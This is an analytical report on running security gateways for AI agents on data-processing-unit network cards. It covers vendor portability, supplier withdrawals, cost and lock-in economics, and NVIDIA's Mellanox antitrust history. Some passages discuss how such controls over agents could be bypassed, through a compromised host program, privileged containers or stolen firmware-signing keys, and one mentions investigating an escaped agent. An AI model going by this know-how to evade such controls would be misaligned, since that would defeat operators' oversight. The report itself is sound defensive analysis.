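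OPI published its first coordinated release, version 0.1.0, on 29 July 2026. The Linux Foundation's *Open Programmable Infrastructure Project Announces First Coordinated Release* (2026) describes 26 code repositories and a "production-grade" pattern that OPI developed with Intel, Red Hat and F5 for running network software on cards. The announcement does not list memory introspection, file permissions or attestation among the release's functions, so an operator would have to handle these separately.

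The DPU Operator applies the same approach to Kubernetes. It uses vendor-specific plugins to find the cards in a cluster, connect them to the network and start containers on them. In a demonstration by Red Hat, which sells the Kubernetes platform OpenShift, an engineer moves a container from an Intel-based card to a Marvell one by changing the container's name and the name of its destination in a short file. This shows that deployment is portable, but not that the software runs equally fast on both cards or blocks the same requests.

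The DPU Operator does not help a company leave BlueField gradually. *DPU Operator*, in the documentation for OpenShift's community edition, OKD, lists Intel's E2100, Marvell's Octeon 10 and Senao's SX904 as supported, but no AMD card, and states that the operator does not support BlueField-3. (Channel Post MEA's *Red Hat Announces Support for Red Hat OpenShift on NVIDIA BlueField DPUs* reports that OpenShift works with BlueField, evidently by another route.) NVIDIA's *DOCA Platform Framework v25.10.0* lists BlueField-3 as the only hardware supported by NVIDIA's own deployment software, which uses configuration files in NVIDIA's format. The company would therefore have to run two management systems side by side during the move.

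| Vendor | OPI | SONiC-DASH | DPU Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Early partner, with a bridge listed in 2023 | Takes part | BlueField-3 not supported |
| AMD | Unclear | In use in Azure | Not listed |
| Intel | Partner in the 2026 release | Unclear | E2100, as a preview |
| Marvell | Early partner, with a bridge listed in 2023 | Unclear | Octeon 10, as a preview |

Red Hat says it formed OPI with companies including NVIDIA, Intel and Marvell. NVIDIA, AMD, Cisco and Xsight Labs attended a February 2026 meeting of the DASH Workgroup (2026). But partnership and attendance are weaker evidence than a supported product, and even the DPU Operator is a "Technology Preview" that Red Hat advises customers not to use in production.

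Moving to the DPU Operator could also weaken the gateway's security, even if its rules stay the same. NVIDIA's zero-trust deployment keeps the host outside the card's management cluster, whereas the DPU Operator runs a program on each host that controls a matching program on the card. An intruder with administrator rights on the host could take over the host program and use it to send commands to the one on the card. The damage would depend on which commands the card accepts, and whoever runs the gateway should test this before relying on the setup.

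Both documented ways of installing the DPU Operator run OpenShift software on the host. That suits a company that manages its own servers, but not a cloud company whose bare-metal tenants choose their own operating systems. OKD's example container runs on the card with "privileged" rights. If a company copied that setting for the gateway, an intruder who exploited a flaw in the proxy might gain control of much more of the card.

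### Functions and keys that stay behind

AMD, Intel and Marvell do not appear to offer an equivalent to Argus. Another vendor's card might also be able to read host memory, but someone would have to write and maintain the software that interprets it. A security agent on the host would be an easier replacement and could supply the gateway with similar information, but an intruder could switch it off.

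Vault, which checks only requests made through a virtual file system, would leave a similar gap. OPI's storage work does not fill it, because SNIA's storage example connects servers to remote disks. A card that presents a disk can refuse access to the whole disk, but it receives requests for numbered blocks, not named files. The operator could instead set permissions on the file server, but these would usually distinguish between servers or user accounts, not between programs running under the same account.

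Attestation keys should never leave the card that holds them, since anyone with a copy could impersonate the card. The new cards have their own keys and certificates from a different manufacturer, so the operator has to configure its verification software to accept these and the new firmware's fingerprints. Any service that releases secrets only to an attested BlueField card would reject the new one until someone changed the service's settings. The gateway's web certificates and the agents' credentials can move, but it is safer to issue new ones and revoke the old, because the retired cards may still hold copies.

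Audit records are partly portable. According to CodiLime's *Open Programmable Infrastructure*, OPI uses OpenTelemetry, an open standard for logs and measurements, so cards from several vendors could report to one system. Old signed records can still be verified if the operator keeps the public keys and certificates. But records from the new gateway would lack whatever Argus supplied. An investigator who found no suspicious processes in them would need to know whether the gateway had checked for them.

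### Two gateways on Marvell's cards

Marvell provides the nearest evidence that an agent gateway can run on another vendor's hardware. Bhamidipati and Inavolu (2026), in *DPU-Offloaded TLS Termination and Session Routing for Stateful MCP Traffic*, present a small proxy for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way for agents to call outside tools. Both work at Marvell. Their proxy runs on the card and handles each request as follows:

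1. The agent opens an encrypted connection, and the proxy decrypts the request.
2. The proxy checks the agent's access token, a signed statement of identity, against keys it has already stored. If the token is invalid, it refuses the request before any tool receives it.
3. If the request belongs to an existing session, the proxy sends it to the server that handled the earlier ones, because MCP servers remember the state of a session.

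The test used a Kubernetes cluster in which one host with a Marvell card ran two MCP servers for a database. It showed that the DPU Operator can manage such a gateway. Bhamidipati and Inavolu give no speed for the proxy, but they publish figures for NGINX, a different proxy, opening encrypted connections on the same type of card. The card's encryption circuits raised the rate from 760 to 3,998 connections per second on one core, from 7,225 to 20,426 on 12 cores, and from 14,100 to the same 20,426 on 22 cores, so the proportional gain shrank as more cores shared the work.

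These circuits would not yet speed up everything in the proxy. Like Tetrate's Envoy, the proxy uses OpenSSL and kernel TLS, but a diagram in the talk marks the hardware encryption beneath them as software "today". Two cards can therefore support the same Linux interface when only one accelerates it in hardware.

The proxy protects tools on the host from outside clients, whereas the operator in this example wants to restrict agents on the host. It also checks who is calling but not what they request, so an agent with a valid token could still delete the database's records. To prevent that, the operator would have to add Open Policy Agent or something similar. Bhamidipati and Inavolu also warn that if Kubernetes places an MCP server on a machine with an ordinary network card, the server gets no proxy. They use placement rules to prevent this, and a company switching cards in stages would need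 them too.

The other gateway, from Marvell, Red Hat and F5, uses NGINX Plus, the commercial edition of NGINX. It performs the same three tasks and also runs through the DPU Operator. Marvell calls the design "production-ready" and describes the operator as portable across vendors' cards, but publishes no measurements with the design. OKD links to instructions for running NGINX on Intel's E2100 through the same operator. This gives the portability claim some support, since NGINX can be deployed on both cards in much the same way.

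Nobody appears to have published a test that moves one set of agent rules between two vendors' cards and compares the results. An operator coming from BlueField would also have to translate its Envoy configuration into NGINX's format, or keep Envoy and give up the ready-made NGINX design.

### When the supplier leaves

Sometimes the customer has no choice about moving. The start-up Fungible sold DPUs and storage systems built on them until January 2023, when Microsoft (2023) announced that it was buying the company and that Fungible's staff would join its own data-centre engineers. Blocks and Files reported that Microsoft had no interest in selling the technology to others, and ITPro's *Microsoft acquires Fungible in “fire sale” to integrate DPU technology* reported that Fungible's products and services would end. An analyst quoted by ITPro expected Microsoft to keep supporting prominent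 customers such as Los Alamos National Laboratory, but customers could no longer expect new models.

Fungible used its own type of processor, and Blocks and Files noted that it was harder to put software on it than on Arm chips. Customers who had ported software to it could not easily reuse that work on a card from NVIDIA or AMD. They also could not switch to the DPU that Microsoft later designed for Azure, because other companies cannot buy it.

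Intel's position is less clear. TechRadar's *Intel is going big on a new type of processor* (2022) reported that the company planned three generations of cards by 2026, the last with an 800-gigabit connection. Intel's *Product Change Notification 860570-00* (2025) discontinued one version of the E2100 in July 2025 and gave customers about nine weeks to place final orders. It named a close replacement, so this was an ordinary change of model. But Intel was also looking for outside investors in its networking business that month, a plan it had dropped by December, according to SiliconANGLE's *Intel scraps plan to spin off NEX networking chip business* (2025).

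Intel still develops such cards. It presented the E2200 at a chip conference in 2025 and has since expanded its work with Google on custom cards. Those custom cards are little help to a company that wants to buy a few hundred, and OKD's list of supported hardware includes the E2100 but not the E2200. Wu and colleagues report that an earlier Microsoft Azure system depended on Intel's Tofino switch chip, which was discontinued, and that mature code for the chip could not be reused directly elsewhere.

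VMware's case shows that the supplier of a common software layer can withdraw it. VMware makes software for running virtual machines in companies' own data centres. Version 8 of its vSphere product moved networking functions from the host to the card, and VMware said at launch that it worked with cards from NVIDIA and AMD. Customers could use one set of tools with either vendor's cards, but only on servers that came with the card installed. VMware limited its network security product to BlueField-2 and AMD Pensando cards.

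The chip company Broadcom, which makes its own network cards, then bought VMware. European regulators had concluded that Broadcom had no economic reason to hold back VMware's work with rival cards. When Blocks and Files asked about the project after the purchase, Broadcom declined to answer, while Dell said it planned to continue.

Broadcom's *DPU is not recognised in VCF 9.0 in any of the workflows* confirms that customers of VMware Cloud Foundation 9.0.0, the suite that includes vSphere, cannot create new clusters that use the cards for networking. It offers no workaround. Broadcom may not have withdrawn support completely, because the reseller SHI still lists optional DPU offload among version 9's features in *VMware VCF 9.1 release*. Affected customers can run VMware's firewall on the host with the same rules, but they lose the separation that the card provided.

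## The price of DPU enforcement and of dependence on one supplier

A company that switches to a different DPU has to pay for new hardware and for moving its software. By then it has already paid to power and maintain the old card for years.

### What a card costs over five years

Few DPU prices are public. Wu and colleagues, who built the defence against floods of QUIC requests, list $3,455 for a BlueField-3 that handles 400 gigabits per second and $4,318 for an Intel card that handles 200. They list no price for AMD's Pensando or Marvell's OCTEON because none is public. They give no date or seller for the prices in their 2026 comparison, so the figures are only a rough guide. A cloud company ordering thousands of cards probably pays less.

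Wu and colleagues list a power draw of 75 watts for both cards. At that draw, a BlueField-3 running continuously for five years would use 3,285 kilowatt-hours, which would cost about $330 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, not counting cooling.

Staff can cost far more than electricity. NVIDIA wrote its guide to a zero-trust deployment with Argus for experienced administrators, engineers and architects, and it describes the set-up as one specific example, so a company with other needs has to adapt it. Suppose one such engineer costs $200,000 a year. That is $200 per card per year for a company with 1,000 cards, but $4,000 for a company with 50, which is more than the card itself costs.

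Firmware updates also take servers out of service. NVIDIA disclosed BlueField flaws on four dates between September 2025 and July 2026. The table assumes four updates a year, each stopping a server for an hour, and earnings of $20 an hour per server.

| Cost per card over five years | Owner of 1,000 cards | Owner of 50 cards |
|---|---|---|
| BlueField-3 | $3,455 | $3,455 |
| Electricity | $329 | $329 |
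| One engineer | $1,000 | $20,000 |
| Server time lost to updates | $400 | $400 |
| Total | $5,184 | $24,184 |

Only the card's price and power draw come from a published source, and software licences and support contracts would be extra. The main result, that a small buyer pays mostly for staff, would still hold under moderate changes to the assumptions. This favours large cloud companies and gives a small company a reason to rent protected servers instead of running its own cards.

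### When the card pays for itself

A DPU can recover some of its cost by taking over work that the host's processors used to do. If it frees a share *s* of a server that costs *C*, the freed capacity is worth *s* × *C*. A DPU priced at *P* therefore pays for itself when *C* is greater than *P*/*s*.

| Share of the server freed | Server price at which the card alone pays | Server price at which the five-year cost pays (1,000 cards) |
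|---|---|---|
| 20% | $17,275 | $25,920 |
| 10% | $34,550 | $51,840 |
| 5% | $69,100 | $103,680 |

The owner of 50 cards would need a server costing about $121,000 even at 20 percent.

This calculation needs two corrections, the first in the DPU's favor and the second against it. Every server needs a network card, so a buyer should subtract the price of the ordinary card that the DPU replaces. If that card costs $1,000, the break-even for the purchase at 20 percent falls to $12,275. But *C* should include only the parts of the server that the DPU relieves of work. Graphics processors usually make up most of the price of an AI server, and freeing the main processors speeds up the graphics processors only if they were waiting for the main processors. If a $300,000 server contains $20,000 of main processors, freeing 5 percent of them is worth $1,000.

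A card that costs more than the server capacity it frees may still be worth buying for the extra security. If a $3,455 card frees 5 percent of a $50,000 server, that capacity is worth $2,500. The buyer therefore pays a net $955, plus running costs, to move the firewall out of an intruder's reach.

The 20 percent in these examples comes from NVIDIA, which says that Sentry on a BlueField-4 can raise agent capacity by "up to 20%", according to Help Net Security. A server that used to run 100 agents could then run 120, which implies that security work had been taking up a sixth of the server.

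The article gives no baseline for the claim. The natural comparison is with a host that runs equivalent checks on its own processors. A company whose servers run no such checks today has no work to move to the DPU, so it would gain no capacity. It would only avoid losing some when it started checking. The 20 percent is also an "up to" figure, which means it is the best case, not the typical one.

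The price is also for the BlueField-3, while the percentage is for the BlueField-4. NVIDIA says the BlueField-4 has four times the memory bandwidth and twice the network bandwidth of the BlueField-3, so it may well cost more. If it cost twice as much, the break-even at 20 percent would be $34,550. NVIDIA sells the BlueField-4 both as a standard PCIe card and in custom forms for its own systems, and a company that buys a whole rack may never see a separate price for the card.

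### What researchers have measured

No independent test of the 20 percent figure appears to be public. The closest evidence comes from scientific computing. *Communication Offloading on SmartNIC DPUs* tests whether a BlueField-3 can speed up scientific programs by taking over their message routing, which means collecting many small messages and sending them on in larger batches. Researchers at KTH in Stockholm and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory ran five programs in three setups. The baseline ran the program and the routing on the same host processor. The other two moved the routing to the card's Arm cores or to a second server processor in the same machine.

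| Program | Speed with routing on the card | Speed with routing on a second processor | Bytes read from memory per byte sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quicksilver (particle simulation) | 1.55× | 1.55× | 72 |
| Sparse transpose (rearranging a table) | 1.40× | 1.51× | 2.3 |
| Histogram (counting values) | 1.13× | 1.77× | 1.5 |
| Shortest path | 0.99× | 1.68× | 0.56 |
| Triangle counting (analysing a network) | 0.83× | 1.35× | 0.53 |

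The card helped most when a program did a lot of local work for each byte it sent, and it could not keep up when a program mostly sent messages. If a 1.55× speedup means 55 percent more capacity, a $3,455 card pays for itself on a server that costs about $6,300. At 1.13×, the server has to cost about $26,600, and at 0.83× the card never pays for itself because it slows the server down.

The card's memory was the bottleneck. A modern Intel server processor can put arriving data straight into its cache, a small store of very fast memory, whereas the BlueField-3 sent the data through its slower main memory first. One program, the routing software, read 249 megabytes from main memory on the server processor and 153 gigabytes on the card, about 625 times as much. To confirm the cause, the researchers ran a second, memory-intensive program on the card, and the main program slowed by 17 percent.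 Adding traffic to the link between the card and the host made no significant difference.

The BlueField-4 may not remove this limit entirely. Its Arm cores come from NVIDIA's Grace processor, so the researchers tested a Grace server with an older network card. The processor fetched 48 percent of the arriving data from main memory, compared with 30 percent on the BlueField-3 and almost none on the Intel machine. They did not test the BlueField-4 itself, and its extra memory bandwidth should help.

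These results do not transfer directly to security. Rules in the card's embedded switch don't use the Arm cores, so slow memory hardly affects them. Sentry's proxy, Tower, is more worrying because it must read and forward every request and does fairly little work per byte, much like the programs that gained nothing. The results also depended heavily on tuning. Larger batches alone made one program 9.5 times faster with the card, which is another reason the engineer in the budget matters.

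Some security tasks suit the card much better. Matching the card in Wu and colleagues' QUIC test would take about 16 servers running the same check with encrypted tokens on their own processors, if the load divided evenly among them. That capacity is worth far more than 20 percent of a server to a company that suffers large floods, but it is worth nothing to a company that never does.

### What a supplier can charge a customer who finds it hard to leave

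All of this assumes that the price stays the same. A company that has built its policy around one maker's card faces a switching cost, which is what it would have to spend or give up to replace that supplier. In the simplest form of the theory, which the economists Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer surveyed in 2007, a supplier can raise its price above a rival's by up to the switching cost, because the customer would lose more by leaving than by paying the difference.

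Suppose a company is replacing 1,000 BlueField cards, and a rival offers an equally good card for $3,455. Switching would cost the company $1 million, because it would have to rewrite its packet-processing code, replace its deployment tools and test everything again. That is $1,000 per card, so NVIDIA could charge almost $4,455 per card and keep the customer.

| Situation | Cost of leaving | Highest price per card |
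|---|---|---|
| Software written for NVIDIA's cards | $1,000,000 | $4,455 |
| Software written for open interfaces | $300,000 | $3,755 |
| A second supplier's cards already in use | $100,000 | $3,555 |

In one round of purchases, a supplier cannot overcharge the company by more in total than the company's cost of leaving that supplier, however many cards it buys. This limits what independence is worth. If keeping a second supplier costs $150,000 a year in extra tests and duplicate tools, the company spends $750,000 over five years to save up to $900,000. But if it has already adopted open interfaces, a second supplier saves only another $200,000, which doesn't cover the expense. Keeping one could still be worthwhile as insurance against a supplier leaving the market, as Fungible did.

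The overcharge is limited because a supplier that has to charge new and old customers the same price will lose new business if it raises that price too far, and because large buyers can bargain. Suppliers also compete for customers who are not yet locked in, sometimes with a discount that they recover later. A low price for the first card is therefore weak evidence that the whole system will be cheap, and a buyer should try to fix the price of replacement cards in the first contract. The supplier can also exploit locked-in customers in other ways, such as providing slower support or charging for software that used to be free.

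The example understates the cost of switching because it assumes that another supplier sells an equal card. At the prices above, Intel's card costs 25 percent more than NVIDIA's and has half the bandwidth. Rivals also appear to have no equivalent to Argus, so a company that depends on Argus would have to add the value of losing it to the cost of switching. The open-source OpenShell is easier to keep after a switch, since Gulf News reports that it can extend to Arm and Intel systems.

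Buying the card as part of a larger system makes switching suppliers much harder still. A company can replace a standard PCIe card in a server with another maker's card. But in a Vera Rubin rack, the BlueField-4 also configures the back-end network adapters, so replacing it would mean giving up Astra or replacing much more than one card.

A second supplier also has to be independent of NVIDIA. Marvell (2026), which makes one of the main alternatives to BlueField, announced in March that NVIDIA had invested $2 billion in it. The two companies will connect Marvell's custom chips to NVIDIA's systems through NVLink Fusion, a version of NVIDIA's link technology that partners can use. The announcement does not give NVIDIA control of Marvell or mention limits on Marvell's DPUs. But Marvell now has more to lose from a conflict with NVIDIA, which matters to buyers who want a rival to keep NVIDIA's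 prices down.

### One company as accelerator, processor, runtime and watchdog

NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says the company's design has agents "think on Rubin, act on Vera and be governed on BlueField". NVIDIA makes all three, as well as OpenShell. Hardwareluxx objected to this in its headline, which translates as "NVIDIA monitors NVIDIA".

Part of the objection to depending on one supplier is that its products can share flaws. NVIDIA reuses components, as any chip company does. The BlueField-3 contains two ConnectX-7 network adapters, and the critical flaws that NVIDIA disclosed in July 2026 affected both the BlueField and ConnectX product lines. The storage version of the BlueField-4 uses the Vera processor, on which NVIDIA also wants companies to run their agents. A flaw in Vera could therefore affect both an agent's host and the card that controls the agent's storage.

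Even a small overlap in the causes of failure removes much of the benefit of a second barrier. Two unrelated barriers that each fail once in 100 attempts would fail together once in 10,000. If a shared flaw caused one in ten of each barrier's failures, they would fail together about 11 times in 10,000.

NVIDIA also signs its own firmware. An attacker who stole a signing key, or a government that compelled NVIDIA to use one, could produce malicious firmware that the hardware would accept as genuine. Separate keys for graphics processors and network cards would limit the damage from the theft of one key. They would help less if an intruder took over the system that holds all the keys, or if someone inside NVIDIA ordered the malicious firmware to be signed. A buyer should ask how NVIDIA keeps its keys separate, though the answer would be hard to verify.

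The third part is NVIDIA's commercial interest in what Sentry reports. An investigation of an escaped agent might find that the fault was in the company's own policy, in OpenShell or in an NVIDIA driver. Most of the evidence would come from software that NVIDIA wrote, and NVIDIA decides which events it can record. There is no public evidence that NVIDIA has used this position to hide a fault, and it publishes bulletins about flaws in its own products. But an outside supplier would have more reason to build software that detects NVIDIA's mistakes.

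### The case for buying everything from one company

The strongest argument for integration is that a separate supplier's card may not be able to control every network path. Astra relies on the direct connection that NVIDIA built between the BlueField-4 and each ConnectX-9. Another company's card in the same tray would need the same access, which NVIDIA would have to provide. Without it, the buyer would have an independent card that could not enforce security on 89 percent of the tray's bandwidth.

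A single supplier is also responsible for every fix. When a fault involves one company's card and another's adapter, each can blame the other while the servers stay vulnerable. Extra companies can also delay updates. Dell, for example, issued an advisory to its customers seven months after one of NVIDIA's security bulletins.

Adding a second supplier helps security if an attacker has to defeat both companies' products to get data out. If either product can change the policy by itself, the second supplier gives the attacker another way in, because defeating the weaker product is enough.

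The case for integration is fairly good for enforcement, since a control that misses most of the traffic is not much use even if it is independent. The case is much weaker for checking whether the enforcement worked. A company can use a BlueField-4 to block traffic and another maker's network switch to count what gets through. It can also send Sentry's records to a system that NVIDIA does not run. The switch would not detect traffic over NVLink or events that stay inside the server, but it could expose a card that let forbidden connections through without reporting them.

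### Mellanox and competition law

NVIDIA acquired BlueField by buying Mellanox, an Israeli maker of network equipment, in a $6.9 billion deal agreed in March 2019. Competition authorities therefore had to consider early on whether the dominant maker of AI accelerators could use that position to sell network cards.

US authorities let the merger waiting period expire in May 2019 without intervening. The European Commission's *Case M.9424* (2019) put NVIDIA's share of the market for separate data-centre graphics processors at 90 to 100 percent in each of the previous three years. The Commission examined whether the merged company could use its strength in graphics processors to push rivals out of networking, or its strength in networking to push out rival makers of graphics processors. Under its test, the Commission considers whether a company could exclude rivals, whether it would profit from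 doing so, and whether competition would suffer significantly.

In its decision, the Commission distinguishes tying from mixed bundling. Tying means that a customer who wants one product must also take another, because of either the contract or the way the products work. Mixed bundling means that the products are available separately but cost less together. NVIDIA would be tying if it refused to sell a rack without BlueField cards, and mixed bundling if it offered a discount for buying both. A security feature that works only between NVIDIA's own parts might count as technical tying. None of these practices is illegal in itself, and the Commission notes that they are common and often harmless.

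The European Commission cleared NVIDIA's purchase of Mellanox in December 2019 without conditions. According to a press release quoted in CRN's *EU Approves Nvidia's $6.9 Billion Acquisition Of Mellanox*, it concluded that the companies mainly sold complementary products and could not use their positions to gain power in neighbouring markets. The Commission's description of NVIDIA's data-centre business at the time covers graphics processors, complete servers and some software, but no server processors or security products. NVIDIA now sells both, so the decision is a poor guide to the company today.

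China's State Administration for Market Regulation, by contrast, approved the deal in April 2020 after almost a year, subject to seven conditions, two of them confidential, as Caixin Global (2020) reported. The law firm Akin Gump's *Nvidia/Mellanox* (2020) lists the main public ones. NVIDIA may not tie or bundle its accelerators with Mellanox equipment. It must keep supplying both on fair terms, keep them compatible with rivals' products, protect those rivals' confidential information and keep the teams for the two product lines apart.

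One condition of China's approval of the Nvidia-Mellanox merger is that customers who buy only the accelerators or only the network equipment must not get worse service, prices or "software functions", according to Light Reading's *China blesses Nvidia-Mellanox marriage*. The condition applies only to the Chinese market. The regulator would have to decide whether it covers a DPU enforcement feature like Astra, which needs a BlueField and NVIDIA's adapters but perhaps not its accelerators.

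In December 2024, China opened an investigation into whether NVIDIA had broken the conditions. Engadget's *Chinese regulators are investigating NVIDIA for potential antitrust violations* mentions a duty to give rivals information about new Mellanox products within 90 days of NVIDIA receiving them. In September 2025, the regulator announced a preliminary finding that NVIDIA had not complied (Chan, 2025, *Nvidia violated antimonopoly laws, China says*).

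This finding is weak evidence that NVIDIA bundles its products. It came during US-China trade talks in Madrid, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Targets Nvidia Over 2020 Deal, Straining Trade Talks* (2025), and may have been partly a bargaining move. NVIDIA has since said in filings that the finding concerns its compliance with US export controls, which required it to sell less powerful products in China. If so, the dispute is about what NVIDIA could legally supply, not about whether it forced customers to buy a network card.

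The case was still open in late 2026, according to a Reuters report in Boursorama's *Selon un député, Nvidia a accepté de conserver ses technologies clés*. NVIDIA could ask for the conditions to end that April, after six years, but they bind it until the regulator formally lifts them. The report also describes a new claim by John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House of Representatives' committee on China. He said NVIDIA's chief lawyer had told Congress in private that the company agreed not to move certain key technology to the US in return for China's approval. Moolenaar did not identify the technology or say whether the promise still holds, and NVIDIA declined to comment. Reuters could not establish whether this was one of the two confidential conditions. Buyers therefore cannot learn from public documents everything NVIDIA has promised governments about its network technology.

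The US Justice Department reportedly began its own competition inquiry into NVIDIA in 2024, and no outcome appears to be public. Subpoenas that NVIDIA received in 2026 concern a separate matter, the smuggling of chips to China, and prosecutors are treating the company as a witness, according to The Standard's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in chip smuggling probes* (2026).

The European Commission has also cleared NVIDIA's purchase of Run:ai, a maker of software for managing graphics processors, again without conditions. The campaign group ARTICLE 19, which had asked for an in-depth investigation, objects in *European Commission* that combining this software with NVIDIA's processors would strengthen the company's dominance. This resembles the concern about Sentry, that useful software can become a reason to keep buying one company's hardware.

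Buyers outside China do not benefit from the 2020 conditions, but they can use them as a model. A contract could require NVIDIA to price each card separately and to provide the same security functions to customers who use another maker's accelerators. NVIDIA might refuse, although it accepted similar terms in order to buy Mellanox.
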